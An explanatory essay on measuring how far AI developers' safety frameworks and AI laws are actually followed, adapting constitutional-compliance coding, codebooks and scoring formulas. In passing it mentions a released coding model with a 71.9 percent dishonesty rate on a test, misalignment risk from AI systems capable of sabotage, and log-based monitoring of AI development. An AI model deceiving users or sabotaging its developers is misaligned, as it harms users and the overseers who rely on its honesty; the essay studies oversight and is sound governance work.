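# Measuring the gap between stated AI safety policies and their actual enforcement

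## What it means for an AI safety policy to be enforced

An AI safety policy is a written rule about what an AI developer must do to keep its systems from causing serious harm. Companies write many of these rules themselves. Most leading developers have published a *safety framework*, a policy on how the company will test for, limit and respond to severe risks from its AI models. Governments, including those of California, New York and the European Union, have written other rules. The text of a rule states what should happen, but it is harder to establish whether anyone acts differently because of it, since most of the relevant conduct takes place inside companies, where outsiders rarely see it.

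Scholars of comparative politics have long had the same problem with constitutions, and their terms also apply to AI safety policies. *De jure* refers to what a written policy or law requires, and *de facto* to what the company or government does in practice. The *gap* is how far practice falls short of the written rule. For example, in *Understanding Institutional Weakness* (2019), the political scientists Brinks, Levitsky and Murillo pointed to Daniel Ortega of Nicaragua, Juan Orlando Hernández of Honduras and Evo Morales of Bolivia, who all overstayed their terms although their constitutions already prohibited it. In *Mind the Gap* (2020), the economist Voigt judged that a huge gap between constitutional text and reality seems to exist in many countries, and that researchers had paid little attention to what determines compliance.

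### Compliance, enforcement and effect

People may mean different things when they say that a policy "is enforced". *Compliance* means that the actor bound by a rule does what the rule requires. *Enforcement* means that someone checks for breaches and imposes consequences for them. A rule has an *effect* if conduct differs from what it would have been without the rule. These often don't occur together.

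France's parity law of 2000 required political parties to field equal numbers of male and female candidates, and fined those that fell short. The larger and richer parties paid the fine and kept fielding more men than women, so the state enforced the law without getting compliance. In Peru, by contrast, everyone could easily comply with recent bans on re-election for mayors, governors and legislators because voters rarely re-elected incumbents anyway, and Brinks and colleagues conclude that the bans changed little. In some places, drivers are so used to wearing seat belts that they might do so even without a law, so the law seems to have little effect today although it was once strong.

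Brinks and colleagues turn the idea of effect into simple arithmetic. Let *po* be the outcome without the rule, *io* the outcome with it, and *io′* the outcome that the text of the rule demands. The strength of the rule is then

S = io − po

while io′ − po is its ambition and io′ − io is the shortfall, or gap. Suppose a company releases ten models a year and would, left to itself, test six of them for dangerous capabilities. Its policy requires tests on all ten, and it tests nine. The gap is one model and the strength of the policy is three. Now suppose that a second company has a policy requiring tests on six models out of ten, and that it tests six, as it would have done anyway. Its gap is zero, and so is the strength of its policy. Anyone who looked only at the gap would rank the second company higher.

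Dividing strength by ambition (3/4 for the first company) does not fully solve this. Brinks and colleagues mostly avoid that ratio because it favors rules with very little ambition. National constitutions show the same problem. Albert (2013), in *Constitutional Text and Political Reality in China*, reported that the legal scholars Law and Versteeg placed China among the 25 worst "sham" constitutions in 1986. By 2006 it had moved to their list of the 25 weakest, which protect few rights on paper or in practice. A country can move from the first list to the second without protecting rights any better, and a company can likewise narrow its gap by deleting commitments.

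S is hard to measure because nobody observes *po*, which is a best estimate of what would have happened without the rule. Brinks and colleagues suggest studying rules where there is real pressure to break them. For example, a human rights treaty is more informative in a country with a history of abuses, such as Argentina, than in one without, such as Costa Rica. By the same reasoning, the most informative cases for an AI safety policy are those where following it would delay a product or cost a lot of money. A company that publishes a test report it had already written for its own engineers has complied, but this is weak evidence that the policy had any effect.

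Effect in this sense is also narrower than success. A mining regulation may aim to protect people living near the mine by requiring or forbidding certain practices. Brinks and colleagues judge the rule's strength by whether those practices changed, and treat the state of the environment as a separate question. For AI, the corresponding question is whether the developer ran the required tests and applied the required safeguards. The world could become more dangerous despite full compliance if the tests were the wrong ones. A developer may also do useful things that no written rule requires, such as bringing in outside testers. This *overperformance* deserves credit, but it does not make up for a breach of another duty.

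### Rules that companies write for themselves

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the concept of a company safety framework in 2023, and the first such policy appeared that September. In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published a policy by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. That is fewer than the twenty that signed, so there is some shortfall even in the duty to have a framework, which is the easiest one for outsiders to check.

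At Seoul, the companies promised to do more than publish their frameworks. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026) describes a promise to world leaders to maintain and follow frameworks with tiered risk thresholds, each of which would trigger specific mitigations. The article comes from the Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks such policies and argues for stricter oversight. The commitments were voluntary and carried no fines.

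Under a typical framework, if a model can do X, the company applies safeguard Y. X is a *capability threshold*. One of Anthropic's is the ability to significantly help people with only basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Y normally includes security for the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to run a copy) and measures against misuse once the model is public. OpenAI's framework has two levels. The company commits not to deploy a model that reaches "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development.

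The twelve policies vary in what they include. METR found capability thresholds in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve contained some kind of deployment safeguard and some provision for accountability.

Companies mostly oversee their own compliance with their AI safety policies. Their staff choose the thresholds, run the tests, decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and judge whether the safeguards are good enough. Some policies provide for outside evaluators or board review, but no public authority enforces the framework unless a law gives one that role. In ordinary regulation, a firm's breach of a rule can be measured separately from the state's failure to enforce it. Under a purely voluntary framework, the company is responsible for both following the rules and enforcing them, so a breach and a failure to enforce will usually be the same decision.

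### Rules that governments write

A public authority is supposed to enforce national and state rules, but in California the companies wrote much of the text it enforces.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on September 29, 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and it took effect in January 2026. The statutory text, archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers of "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

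A developer of that size must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, mitigations, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of using its own models internally. The law lets the company choose its own thresholds and safeguards, but penalizes a company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".

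Under SB 53, a large Californian developer that ignores its own safety framework breaks the law, whereas before it would only have broken a promise. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General may sue to collect it. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis.

Several other duties in SB 53 bear on what outsiders can find out:

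- A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days.
- It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, although the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.
- With each new model it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results.
- It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

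Incident reports filed under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on them, but only with anonymized and aggregated information. The public will therefore have no evidence of whether many commitments were kept. Those commitments are *unobserved*, not necessarily broken. The state can also sue under other laws. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) describes a November 2026 suit that alleges public nuisance and unfair competition.

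New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and uses the same computing and revenue thresholds. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that large developers must register with the state and publish a safety framework, and that all frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Gallagher adds that the law, like California's, requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported a dedicated enforcement team in November. That team can't enforce the Act until January, so New York has so far shown only that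 it is preparing to enforce it.

The European Union's AI Act is much broader, covering many uses of AI as well as the models themselves. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to fine model providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice gives companies a recognized way to show that they comply. Under one measure that METR quotes, signatories define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. As in California, the company sets many of the thresholds itself, though the code constrains how it sets them.

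### How written rules turn out weak

Brinks and colleagues classify weak institutions by how S ends up near zero. Each type has a counterpart in AI. All the examples here come from Gallagher's article, so they reflect an advocate's reading of events.

*Noncompliance* occurs when a rule requires a real change in behavior and the people it binds disregard it. Officials may never have intended to enforce it, or may lack the inspectors and political backing to do so. In an AI example of noncompliance, xAI released a coding model that had a 71.9 percent dishonesty rate on a test, a week after publishing a framework that barred deployment above 50 percent. xAI replied that the threshold didn't apply to a coding model. Noncompliance also includes rules with penalties too small to matter, like the French parity fines. Gallagher puts SB 53 in this category, noting that Anthropic's revenue was reportedly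 nearing $20 billion a year. At that rate, the law's $1 million cap on fines equals about 26 minutes of revenue. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because the cap applies per violation and a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules could hurt it more than the fine.

A compliance check will miss *insignificance*, the type in which everyone obeys the rule but nothing would change if it vanished. Brinks and colleagues cite laws in Mexico, Peru and elsewhere that require consultation with indigenous communities before mining or drilling begins but give those communities no power to stop the project, which then goes ahead. Gallagher sees something similar in the separate, thinner framework that Anthropic published to satisfy SB 53. By her account, the framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding mitigations to them. She argues that an auditor would probably find that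 Anthropic had followed it, because it is so easy to follow.

*Instability* means that the rule changes whenever it would bind someone. Ecuador replaced its ban on presidential re-election with a two-term limit in 2008, voted in 2015 to abolish term limits, and then restored them under the next president. The AI example is Anthropic, which in February 2026 removed its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Whether one rewrite amounts to instability is debatable. Brinks and colleagues reserve the term for frequent changes in contradictory directions, and stress that strong rules must sometimes adapt, as when a legislature raises the minimum wage to keep up with inflation. Their test is whether S survives the change, which for an AI policy means whether the new text still requires anything burdensome that the company would not have done anyway.

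### Commitments that have not come due

The natural unit to count in any of these judgments is the *commitment*, which is one checkable duty in a policy or law, with a named actor, action and trigger. A commitment is *triggered* once its conditions hold, so that the duty applies.

Many of the most important commitments in safety frameworks may never have been triggered. Meta's framework commits the company to stop developing a model that reaches its critical risk threshold if it cannot mitigate the risk. If no Meta model has reached that threshold, Meta has neither kept nor broken this commitment. In formal logic, an if-then statement with a false "if" part counts as true, so a coder who followed that convention would mark the commitment as kept. That would be a serious mistake, because a company could then raise its score by adding promises about unlikely events.

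We can also infer very little about what a company will do later from its clean record on a duty that has never been triggered. Brinks and colleagues argue that when no powerful actor has yet had a reason to break a rule, we can't observe the rule's strength until circumstances change. Argentina's constitution, for example, long required the president to be Catholic. The requirement looked secure while it excluded nobody with political influence, but Argentina dropped it fairly quickly once non-Catholics became politically relevant.

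An AI company usually decides for itself whether the trigger has been met. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, although Gallagher reports that he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. A commitment should therefore be recorded as "untriggered" only if there is evidence, such as published test results well below the threshold. If the company has released no results, the commitment should be recorded as "unobserved". Sometimes the dispute is about whether the trigger was met. OpenAI rejects the claim that its GPT-5.3-Codex release broke its framework, arguing that the safeguards in question were never due.

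## Coding what a policy commits its author to do

Checking whether a company kept its commitments requires first listing them. This is difficult with safety frameworks because they mix firm duties with aspirations, background and descriptions of current practice, often within one paragraph. Political scientists had the same problem with constitutions, and most of their procedure also applies to safety frameworks.

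The Comparative Constitutions Project records what national constitutions contain. Its researchers began with a chronology of constitutional events and then gathered English texts for the vast majority of them, according to the project's *Research Design*. They also wrote a survey of more than 650 questions about each text. The project's *Cataloging the Contents of Constitutions* describes the coding process. Two students answer the survey independently and cite the article behind each answer. A "reconciler" (a principal investigator or senior research assistant) then checks both sets of answers for errors and resolves disagreements. Coders can post questions about unclear provisions to a message board, and the investigators' answers become searchable precedents.

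Each step is useful for coding AI policies. If two careful readers disagree about what a clause requires, the clause is probably ambiguous, which is worth knowing before accusing a company of breaking it. Citations let outsiders check the coding. Precedents keep coders from reading "as appropriate" strictly in one company's framework and loosely in another's.

Under the coding rules in the Comparative Constitutions Project's *Frequently Asked Questions*, coders answer "no" only if the constitution explicitly denies something, and "not specified" if the topic is absent. A third answer, "left explicitly to non-constitutional law", covers provisions that leave the matter to later legislation. An AI company might likewise state that it will not publish its test results, never mention publication, or promise to settle the matter in a later document. Coding all three as "no commitment" would hide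 the difference between refusing, staying silent and deferring.

### A codebook for AI safety policies

A codebook for AI policies needs one entry per commitment, with at least the nine fields shown below. The worked example comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the newest version in METR's archive *Published company policies*. The clause concerns models that Anthropic uses internally and covers two kinds of risk, high-stakes misalignment (roughly, an AI system with enough access and autonomy to carry out serious sabotage) and the automation of research.

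| Field | Entry for the clause |
|---|---|
| Actor | Anthropic. A named post, the Responsible Scaling Officer, is responsible for implementing the policy as a whole. |
| Action | Publish an analysis of the individual model's relevant risks. |
| Trigger | Anthropic determines that an internally deployed model could pose risks of either kind that go well beyond those of every model whose risks it has publicly analyzed. |
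| Threshold | "Significantly exceed", with no number or test. |
| Deadline | 30 days after the determination. |
| Who decides | Anthropic. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls on interpretation. |
| Exceptions | None in the clause. The policy permits redactions in the company's regular Risk Reports, and whether they are also allowed here is not specified. |
| Stated consequence | None for this clause in particular. Staff can report noncompliance, which the company promises to investigate and correct. |
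| Version date | July 8, 2026. |

Outsiders can see whether Anthropic published an analysis, but not whether it met the 30-day deadline. The 30 days start when Anthropic determines that a model is significantly riskier than its predecessors, and the clause doesn't require the company to announce when it made the determination or to make it by a set date. Suppose it deploys a model internally on September 1, makes the determination on October 15, and publishes on November 10. It has met the deadline with four days to spare, though staff have been using the model for ten weeks. If it publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it missed the deadline or never made the determination, so a coder should record the commitment as unobserved. Some of this information may become public later, because Anthropic also promises to discuss such deployments in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every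 three to six months.

Coders also have to read beyond the clause they are coding. In a table in Version 3.4, Anthropic states that it "will" achieve an "eyes on everything" state once AI can automate research on a large scale. In this state, Anthropic would have comprehensive logs of its AI development, and AI systems would search them for problems. "Will" normally marks a firm duty, but according to a footnote, this column only summarizes commitments from elsewhere. The matching item is a goal in the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap, and Anthropic describes the Roadmap's goals as "not hard commitments". The right entry is therefore a public goal, plus a firm duty to report on progress towards it.

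In another clause, Anthropic promises either to keep its practices in line with the safeguards described in a Risk Report or to track and report noteworthy deviations. A coder who recorded only the first option would count a reported deviation as a breach.

A finished codebook might have a hundred entries per company, some much more important than others. A promise to delay a model matters much more than a promise to keep the policy on a website. Constitutions also mix major and minor provisions, such as those on presidential term limits and the flag. Albert, Barak-Corren and colleagues had twelve comparative constitutional scholars rate the importance of 340 provisions. A similar panel could set weights for AI commitments, ideally before its members see how any company scores.

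### What twelve frameworks contain

The simplest coding records only whether a policy contains a given element. METR used it to compare the twelve company frameworks available in December 2025. Eleven provided for the security of model weights, and nine set out when or how often to run tests. Only seven addressed drawing out a model's full capabilities during testing. Without this step, a test can make a model look safer than it is. Magic and NVIDIA had conditions only for halting development, while Naver, Amazon and xAI had conditions only for halting deployment.

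Coding only whether a policy contains an element is quick, and different coders will mostly agree. But it can make a weak policy look stronger than it is. METR counts xAI among the nine companies with capability thresholds, but the sentence it quotes from xAI's framework refers to thresholds that the company "may utilize".

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI graded the same twelve companies in much more detail in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). SaferAI has published ratings of AI companies' risk management since 2024. The team drew up 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, they recorded a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

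Each score was 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. A score of 0 means the framework never mentions the matter, 10 means it barely acknowledges the matter, and 50 means it addresses the matter moderately well but with important gaps. The steps are smaller at the ends of the scale because the team wanted to separate a complete absence from a token mention. Firm wording ("we will") scores higher than discretionary wording ("we may consider").

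Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33 percent and a median of 18 percent. The team also calculated a "peer ceiling" by combining the highest score any company achieved on each criterion, using the usual weights. A company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would score 54 percent, three times the median.

| Heading | Median | Highest company | Peer ceiling |
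|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |

The peer ceiling is more informative than the median because every commitment it includes has already been put in writing by at least one company. The median of 18 percent mostly reflects the choice of standard, since Stelling and colleagues deliberately measured a young industry against practices that other industries took decades to develop. It doesn't mean that companies keep 18 percent of their promises. The gap between ceiling and median is largest in governance, where a company needs no scientific advance to copy its peers. G42, an Emirati AI company, scored 90 percent for having a management committee on AI risk, while the median company scored zero. Seven of the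 twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

Stelling and colleagues stress that they scored only what companies had written, and could not tell whether a company does more or less than that. They scored whether a process was present, not how good it was, so a company could earn high marks for clear capability thresholds that are far too lenient. The choice of what to code also changes the rankings. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind (21 percent to 20 percent), whereas AI Lab Watch, which looks at conduct more broadly, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. Stelling and colleagues attribute their result to Meta's more explicit commitments on modeling risks and monitoring released models. They also disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. An outside coder should repeat the scoring in that case.

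### Wording that nobody can check

Stelling and colleagues' most important finding for measuring enforcement is that vague commitments make it difficult to predict what a company will decide, to judge whether its planned response is adequate, or to determine whether it kept its word. Most of the companies attach phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to significant actions, including pausing development. Their thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

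A coder can test a clause by writing down, before looking at any conduct, what would count as a breach. Microsoft commits to re-evaluating its models at least every six months, so going seven months without a new evaluation would be a breach. G42 promises to seek outside experts' advice on its assessments "as deemed appropriate". If it never asks anyone, it may have deemed advice inappropriate, so no observation would count as a breach. A clause like that should have its own code, such as "untestable", to separate it from commitments that are testable but unobserved. An auditor with access to the company's records could find out whether it kept an unobserved commitment, but would have no standard for judging whether it kept an untestable one.

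Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors. To test such a clause, coders need evidence about the other companies as well. Stelling and colleagues point out that companies using each other as the baseline could all lower their standards together without any of them breaching its own framework.

There are decent reasons for loose wording. Nobody knows which tests will be informative two years from now, and Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required evaluations every three months. In its published history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that one round finished three days late, and that the next version extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The same revision replaced some specific testing rules, including a sixfold safety buffer, with more general requirements, because the company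 judged that specific methods go out of date and that the science could not yet support precise buffers. These changes may well have improved the testing. But the three-day delay was detectable only because the old policy set a numerical deadline, and a policy with fewer numbers will produce fewer detectable shortfalls even if conduct stays the same.

### Agreement between coders, human or machine

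Coding is only useful if different people who read the same clause would usually code it the same way. The Comparative Constitutions Project can check this directly, since its two coders work independently. In Stelling and colleagues' study, one researcher scored three of the headings, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the scores. The team then revised the scores until few disagreements remained. This helps keep scores consistent across companies, but the reviewers started from an existing score, so their agreement is weak evidence of how often two people coding independently would match. Someone else could test this using the team's published reasoning, which runs to more than 100,000 words.

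Raw agreement can be misleading, so researchers usually correct it for chance. If A is the share of clauses on which two coders agree, and E is the share on which they would agree by luck, a common measure is

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

Suppose two coders each label 90 percent of clauses "firm" and 10 percent "discretionary". If they assigned these labels at random, they would agree on 82 percent of clauses (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Actual agreement of 85 percent would then give a κ of only about 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For safety frameworks, it makes sense to report κ for each field, because coders will rarely disagree about the version date but may often disagree about the trigger or the exceptions, which decide whether a company was in breach.

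The same standard applies to a language model that does the coding. Machine coding is attractive because companies often revise long documents, and a model can reread every version with the same codebook. To validate the model, researchers should have people code a sample of clauses independently, then compare the model's agreement with each person to the people's agreement with one another. The sample should include awkward cases, such as the "will" in Anthropic's table that refers back to a nonbinding goal. Two runs of one model aren't two independent coders, since they are likely to share misreadings. A company's own model is a poor choice for coding that company's policy or its rivals' policies. For now, a sensible arrangement would be to use the model as one of the two coders, keep a human as the reconciler, and require the model to cite the passage behind every answer.

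### When the text changes

Anthropic has published nine versions of its framework since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. The largest change came with version 3.0 on February 24, 2026. The previous version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), presented the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment and moved many of the stronger safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow if other companies don't. In exchange, it introduced the Risk Reports and the Roadmap.

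A coder who misses exceptions and conditions can overstate how much a policy has changed. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, Williams and Freund compare the new policy with the old one. They point out that a footnote in the old policy already allowed an exception to the promise to pause. In the first version, the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", but the second version broadened it to cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. A coder who skipped the footnote would record an unconditional promise to pause in 2025 and no promise in 2026. A more careful coder would record a promise with a wide exception in 2025 and a much narrower promise in 2026, because Anthropic still commits to delaying development if, for example, it has or will soon have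 a highly capable model and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close. Williams and Freund describe the shift as a change of starting point. The old policy began with strong safeguards that Anthropic could lower if competitors did not match them, and the new one begins with weaker safeguards that Anthropic will raise if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards envisaged for later models, such as security against the most capable state hackers. Anthropic says it could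 have defined those safeguards in a way that made compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first and became more positive as they studied it. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, but they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company would not keep. I think a codebook should record that Anthropic dropped the duty, when it did so and what reason it gave, and leave readers to decide whether the reason was good enough.

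In December 2025, shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company said the new document would be its framework under SB 53 and other regulations, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, objects that Anthropic now has a detailed policy that isn't legally binding and a legally binding one that is vague. She fears that other companies will do the same.

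Anthropic's explanation is reasonable as far as it goes, since a company that could be fined for every sentence of its most ambitious policy might write a less ambitious one. But her criticism matters for measurement. If the compliance document is Anthropic's framework for legal purposes, SB 53's duties to follow the framework and justify changes to it presumably don't extend to the voluntary policy, where the promise to pause used to be. Each codebook entry should therefore record which document it comes from and whether it is legally enforceable. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive. Anthropic's score of 34 percent, the highest in their study, is therefore for a text that the company has since replaced and had not designated for SB 53.

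### Judging practice by the text in force

Smaller amendments can also change whether the same conduct breaches a policy. The table compares version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.4, which took effect less than five months later.

| Subject | Version 3.0 (February 24, 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 8, 2026) | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees unredacted Risk Reports | All staff with regular clearance | At least 200 employees | Looser |
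| Models a Risk Report must cover | Public models at the time of publication | Public models as of a date up to 30 days earlier | Looser |
| Trigger for the 30-day analysis | Significant risks beyond those of public models | Risks of two kinds, significantly beyond those of any model already analyzed in public | Narrower |
| Choice of external reviewers | After consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board | With the Trust's approval | Tighter |
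| Redactions in public reports | No duty to disclose each one | Must disclose that each one exists | Tighter |

If Anthropic had given an unredacted report to 300 employees, out of a larger number with regular clearance, it would have broken the policy on July 7 but complied with it on July 8. The last row shows a change that made the policy stricter. Anthropic says that its previous Risk Report already disclosed its redactions, which went beyond what the policy required then but would only meet the requirement now. A coder who judged both reports by the policy text on the website on the day of coding would get at least one of them wrong.

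Researchers therefore need a dated copy of every version, because summaries can leave out changes. On its web page, Anthropic describes version 2.1, from March 2025, as a set of minor updates and mentions a new commitment to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards. In the longer changelog inside the policy, it adds that it had decided to drop an older commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. Someone who relied on the web page would have missed that deletion. Anthropic keeps its old versions online, and METR's archive provides a copy outside the company's control.

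When a constitution is amended, the Comparative Constitutions Project's software lets coders import the answers for the existing version and edit only what changed. Coders of AI policies could do the same and label each change as an addition, a deletion, a tightening or a loosening. This takes little work for most revisions, although a full rewrite like version 3.0 needs coding from scratch.

Judging conduct by the text in force is fair to the company, but a company could then keep a perfect record by deleting each duty the day before it applied. Anthropic's policy allows it to publish a new version on the day that version takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning. For each clause a company loosens, the codebook should therefore also record how soon the old version would have applied. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its "ASL-3" security standard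 must withstand, and it activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time the same month. The company argued that the relevant dangers did not depend on theft by insiders. That may be right, but coders should still record the timing. The archive should also include drafts. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds that were missing from the final version, published in August 2025. A month earlier, xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's thresholds.

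## Calculating the gap between promise and practice

To calculate the gap, researchers need a coded list of commitments, evidence of what the company or government did about each one, and a formula to combine the two. The choice of formula matters a lot because two reasonable formulas can rank the same pair of companies in opposite orders.

### Three formulas

*The comparative constitutional compliance database* (Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt, 2023) reviews the formulas that scholars have applied to constitutions and adds a new one. The three formulas below all start from a checklist of possible duties. Let *n* be the number of duties on the checklist, *P* the number that the text promises, *K* the number of promises kept, and *D* the number of duties that the government carries out, promised or not.

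Law and Versteeg, the legal scholars who ranked the world's "sham" constitutions, measured the share of promises kept:

share = K / P

Their checklist had 15 rights, including protection from torture and the right to education, and they applied it to 729 constitutions from 188 countries. A country could earn part of a point for a right it partly protected, so K need not be a whole number. Rights that a constitution doesn't promise don't affect its share.

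Metelska-Szaniawska (2021), in *Post-socialist constitutions*, instead subtracted practice from promise, using seven civil and political rights:

difference = (P − D) / n

This runs from −1 to +1, and here a high score is bad, because it means that the constitution promises more than the government delivers. D includes good conduct that nobody promised, so overperformance offsets breaches. A country that breaks three promises but respects three rights missing from its constitution scores zero, as does a country that keeps every promise and does nothing more. This is a serious flaw in a measure of compliance, and Gutmann and colleagues reject the formula for that reason. It would also matter often, since Metelska-Szaniawska and Lewczuk (2019), in *Constitutional Overperformance*, found in a sample of more than 100 countries that overperformance is common. The fix is to split the difference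 into two parts:

difference = (P − K) / n − (D − K) / n

The first part is broken promises and the second is overperformance. Reporting them separately loses no information and lets readers see whether a gap of zero means a clean record or broken promises offset by overperformance.

Gutmann and colleagues score each rule 1 if the constitution promises it and the government keeps it, 0 if the constitution promises it and the government breaks it, and 0.5 if the constitution doesn't promise it. Their reasoning is that a country starts at 0.5 and can move up or down only by making a commitment. If we take a simple mean over the checklist, the score is

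score = [K + 0.5 × (n − P)] / n

which we can rearrange as

score = 0.5 + (P / n) × (share − 0.5)

The score is the share pulled towards 0.5, more strongly when the text promises less of the checklist. If the text promises everything on the checklist, the score equals the share.

### Two labs and ten possible commitments

Suppose a checklist for AI developers has ten possible commitments, and the conditions under which each one applies have been met. Lab A promises two, keeps both, and carries out a third that it never promised. Lab B promises all ten and keeps eight.

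| Measure | Lab A | Lab B | Better lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of promises kept | 2/2 = 1.0 | 8/10 = 0.8 | A |
| 1/0/0.5 score | (2 + 4)/10 = 0.6 | (8 + 0)/10 = 0.8 | B |
| Promise minus practice | (2 − 3)/10 = −0.1 | (10 − 8)/10 = 0.2 | A |

The share of promises kept shows how far we can rely on a lab's word. A scores higher because it has never broken a promise and B has broken two, although two promises are thin evidence of A's reliability. The 1/0/0.5 score also reflects how much each lab has promised. A gets little credit because it was silent on eight of the ten subjects, and the one good thing it did without promising adds nothing to its score. Promise minus practice compares how much a lab does overall with how much it promised overall, and A does better because it promised so little. None of the three measures conduct alone, on which B is far ahead, with eight duties carried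 out to A's three.

A perfect share is therefore compatible with very low standards. *Constitutional Variation among Strains of Authoritarianism* (Law and Versteeg, 2014) calls this constitutional modesty. Some authoritarian constitutions describe the regime quite accurately. Saudi Arabia's, for example, requires the media to use courteous language and conform to state regulation. A government can honor such a text without protecting freedom of speech.

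Law and Versteeg evidently wanted their list of the worst offenders to reflect how much each country promised as well. In I-CONnect's *Uganda at 50 and the problem of "sham constitutions"* (2012), Law explained that the lowest scores went to countries that promise a wide range of rights and fail to uphold them, and that countries that promise little don't score too badly however they behave. Sudan scored worst, with Zimbabwe close behind. The share alone wouldn't produce that pattern, since a constitution with two promises, both broken, gets the same zero as one with fifteen broken promises. So anyone who publishes shares for AI companies should print P next to them.

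Scoring silence as 0.5 is a choice that can decide the ranking. If silence scores *s* instead, Lab A scores (2 + 8s)/10 while Lab B stays at 0.8, so A overtakes B once *s* is above 0.75. A value below 0.5 is also defensible, because a company that says nothing about securing its model weights has arguably done worse than stay neutral, particularly if it promised at the Seoul summit to publish a framework covering severe risks. A neutral midpoint made sense for Gutmann and colleagues because they were measuring compliance with whatever each society had chosen to write down. For AI policies, it would be sensible to try several values and report any rankings that change.

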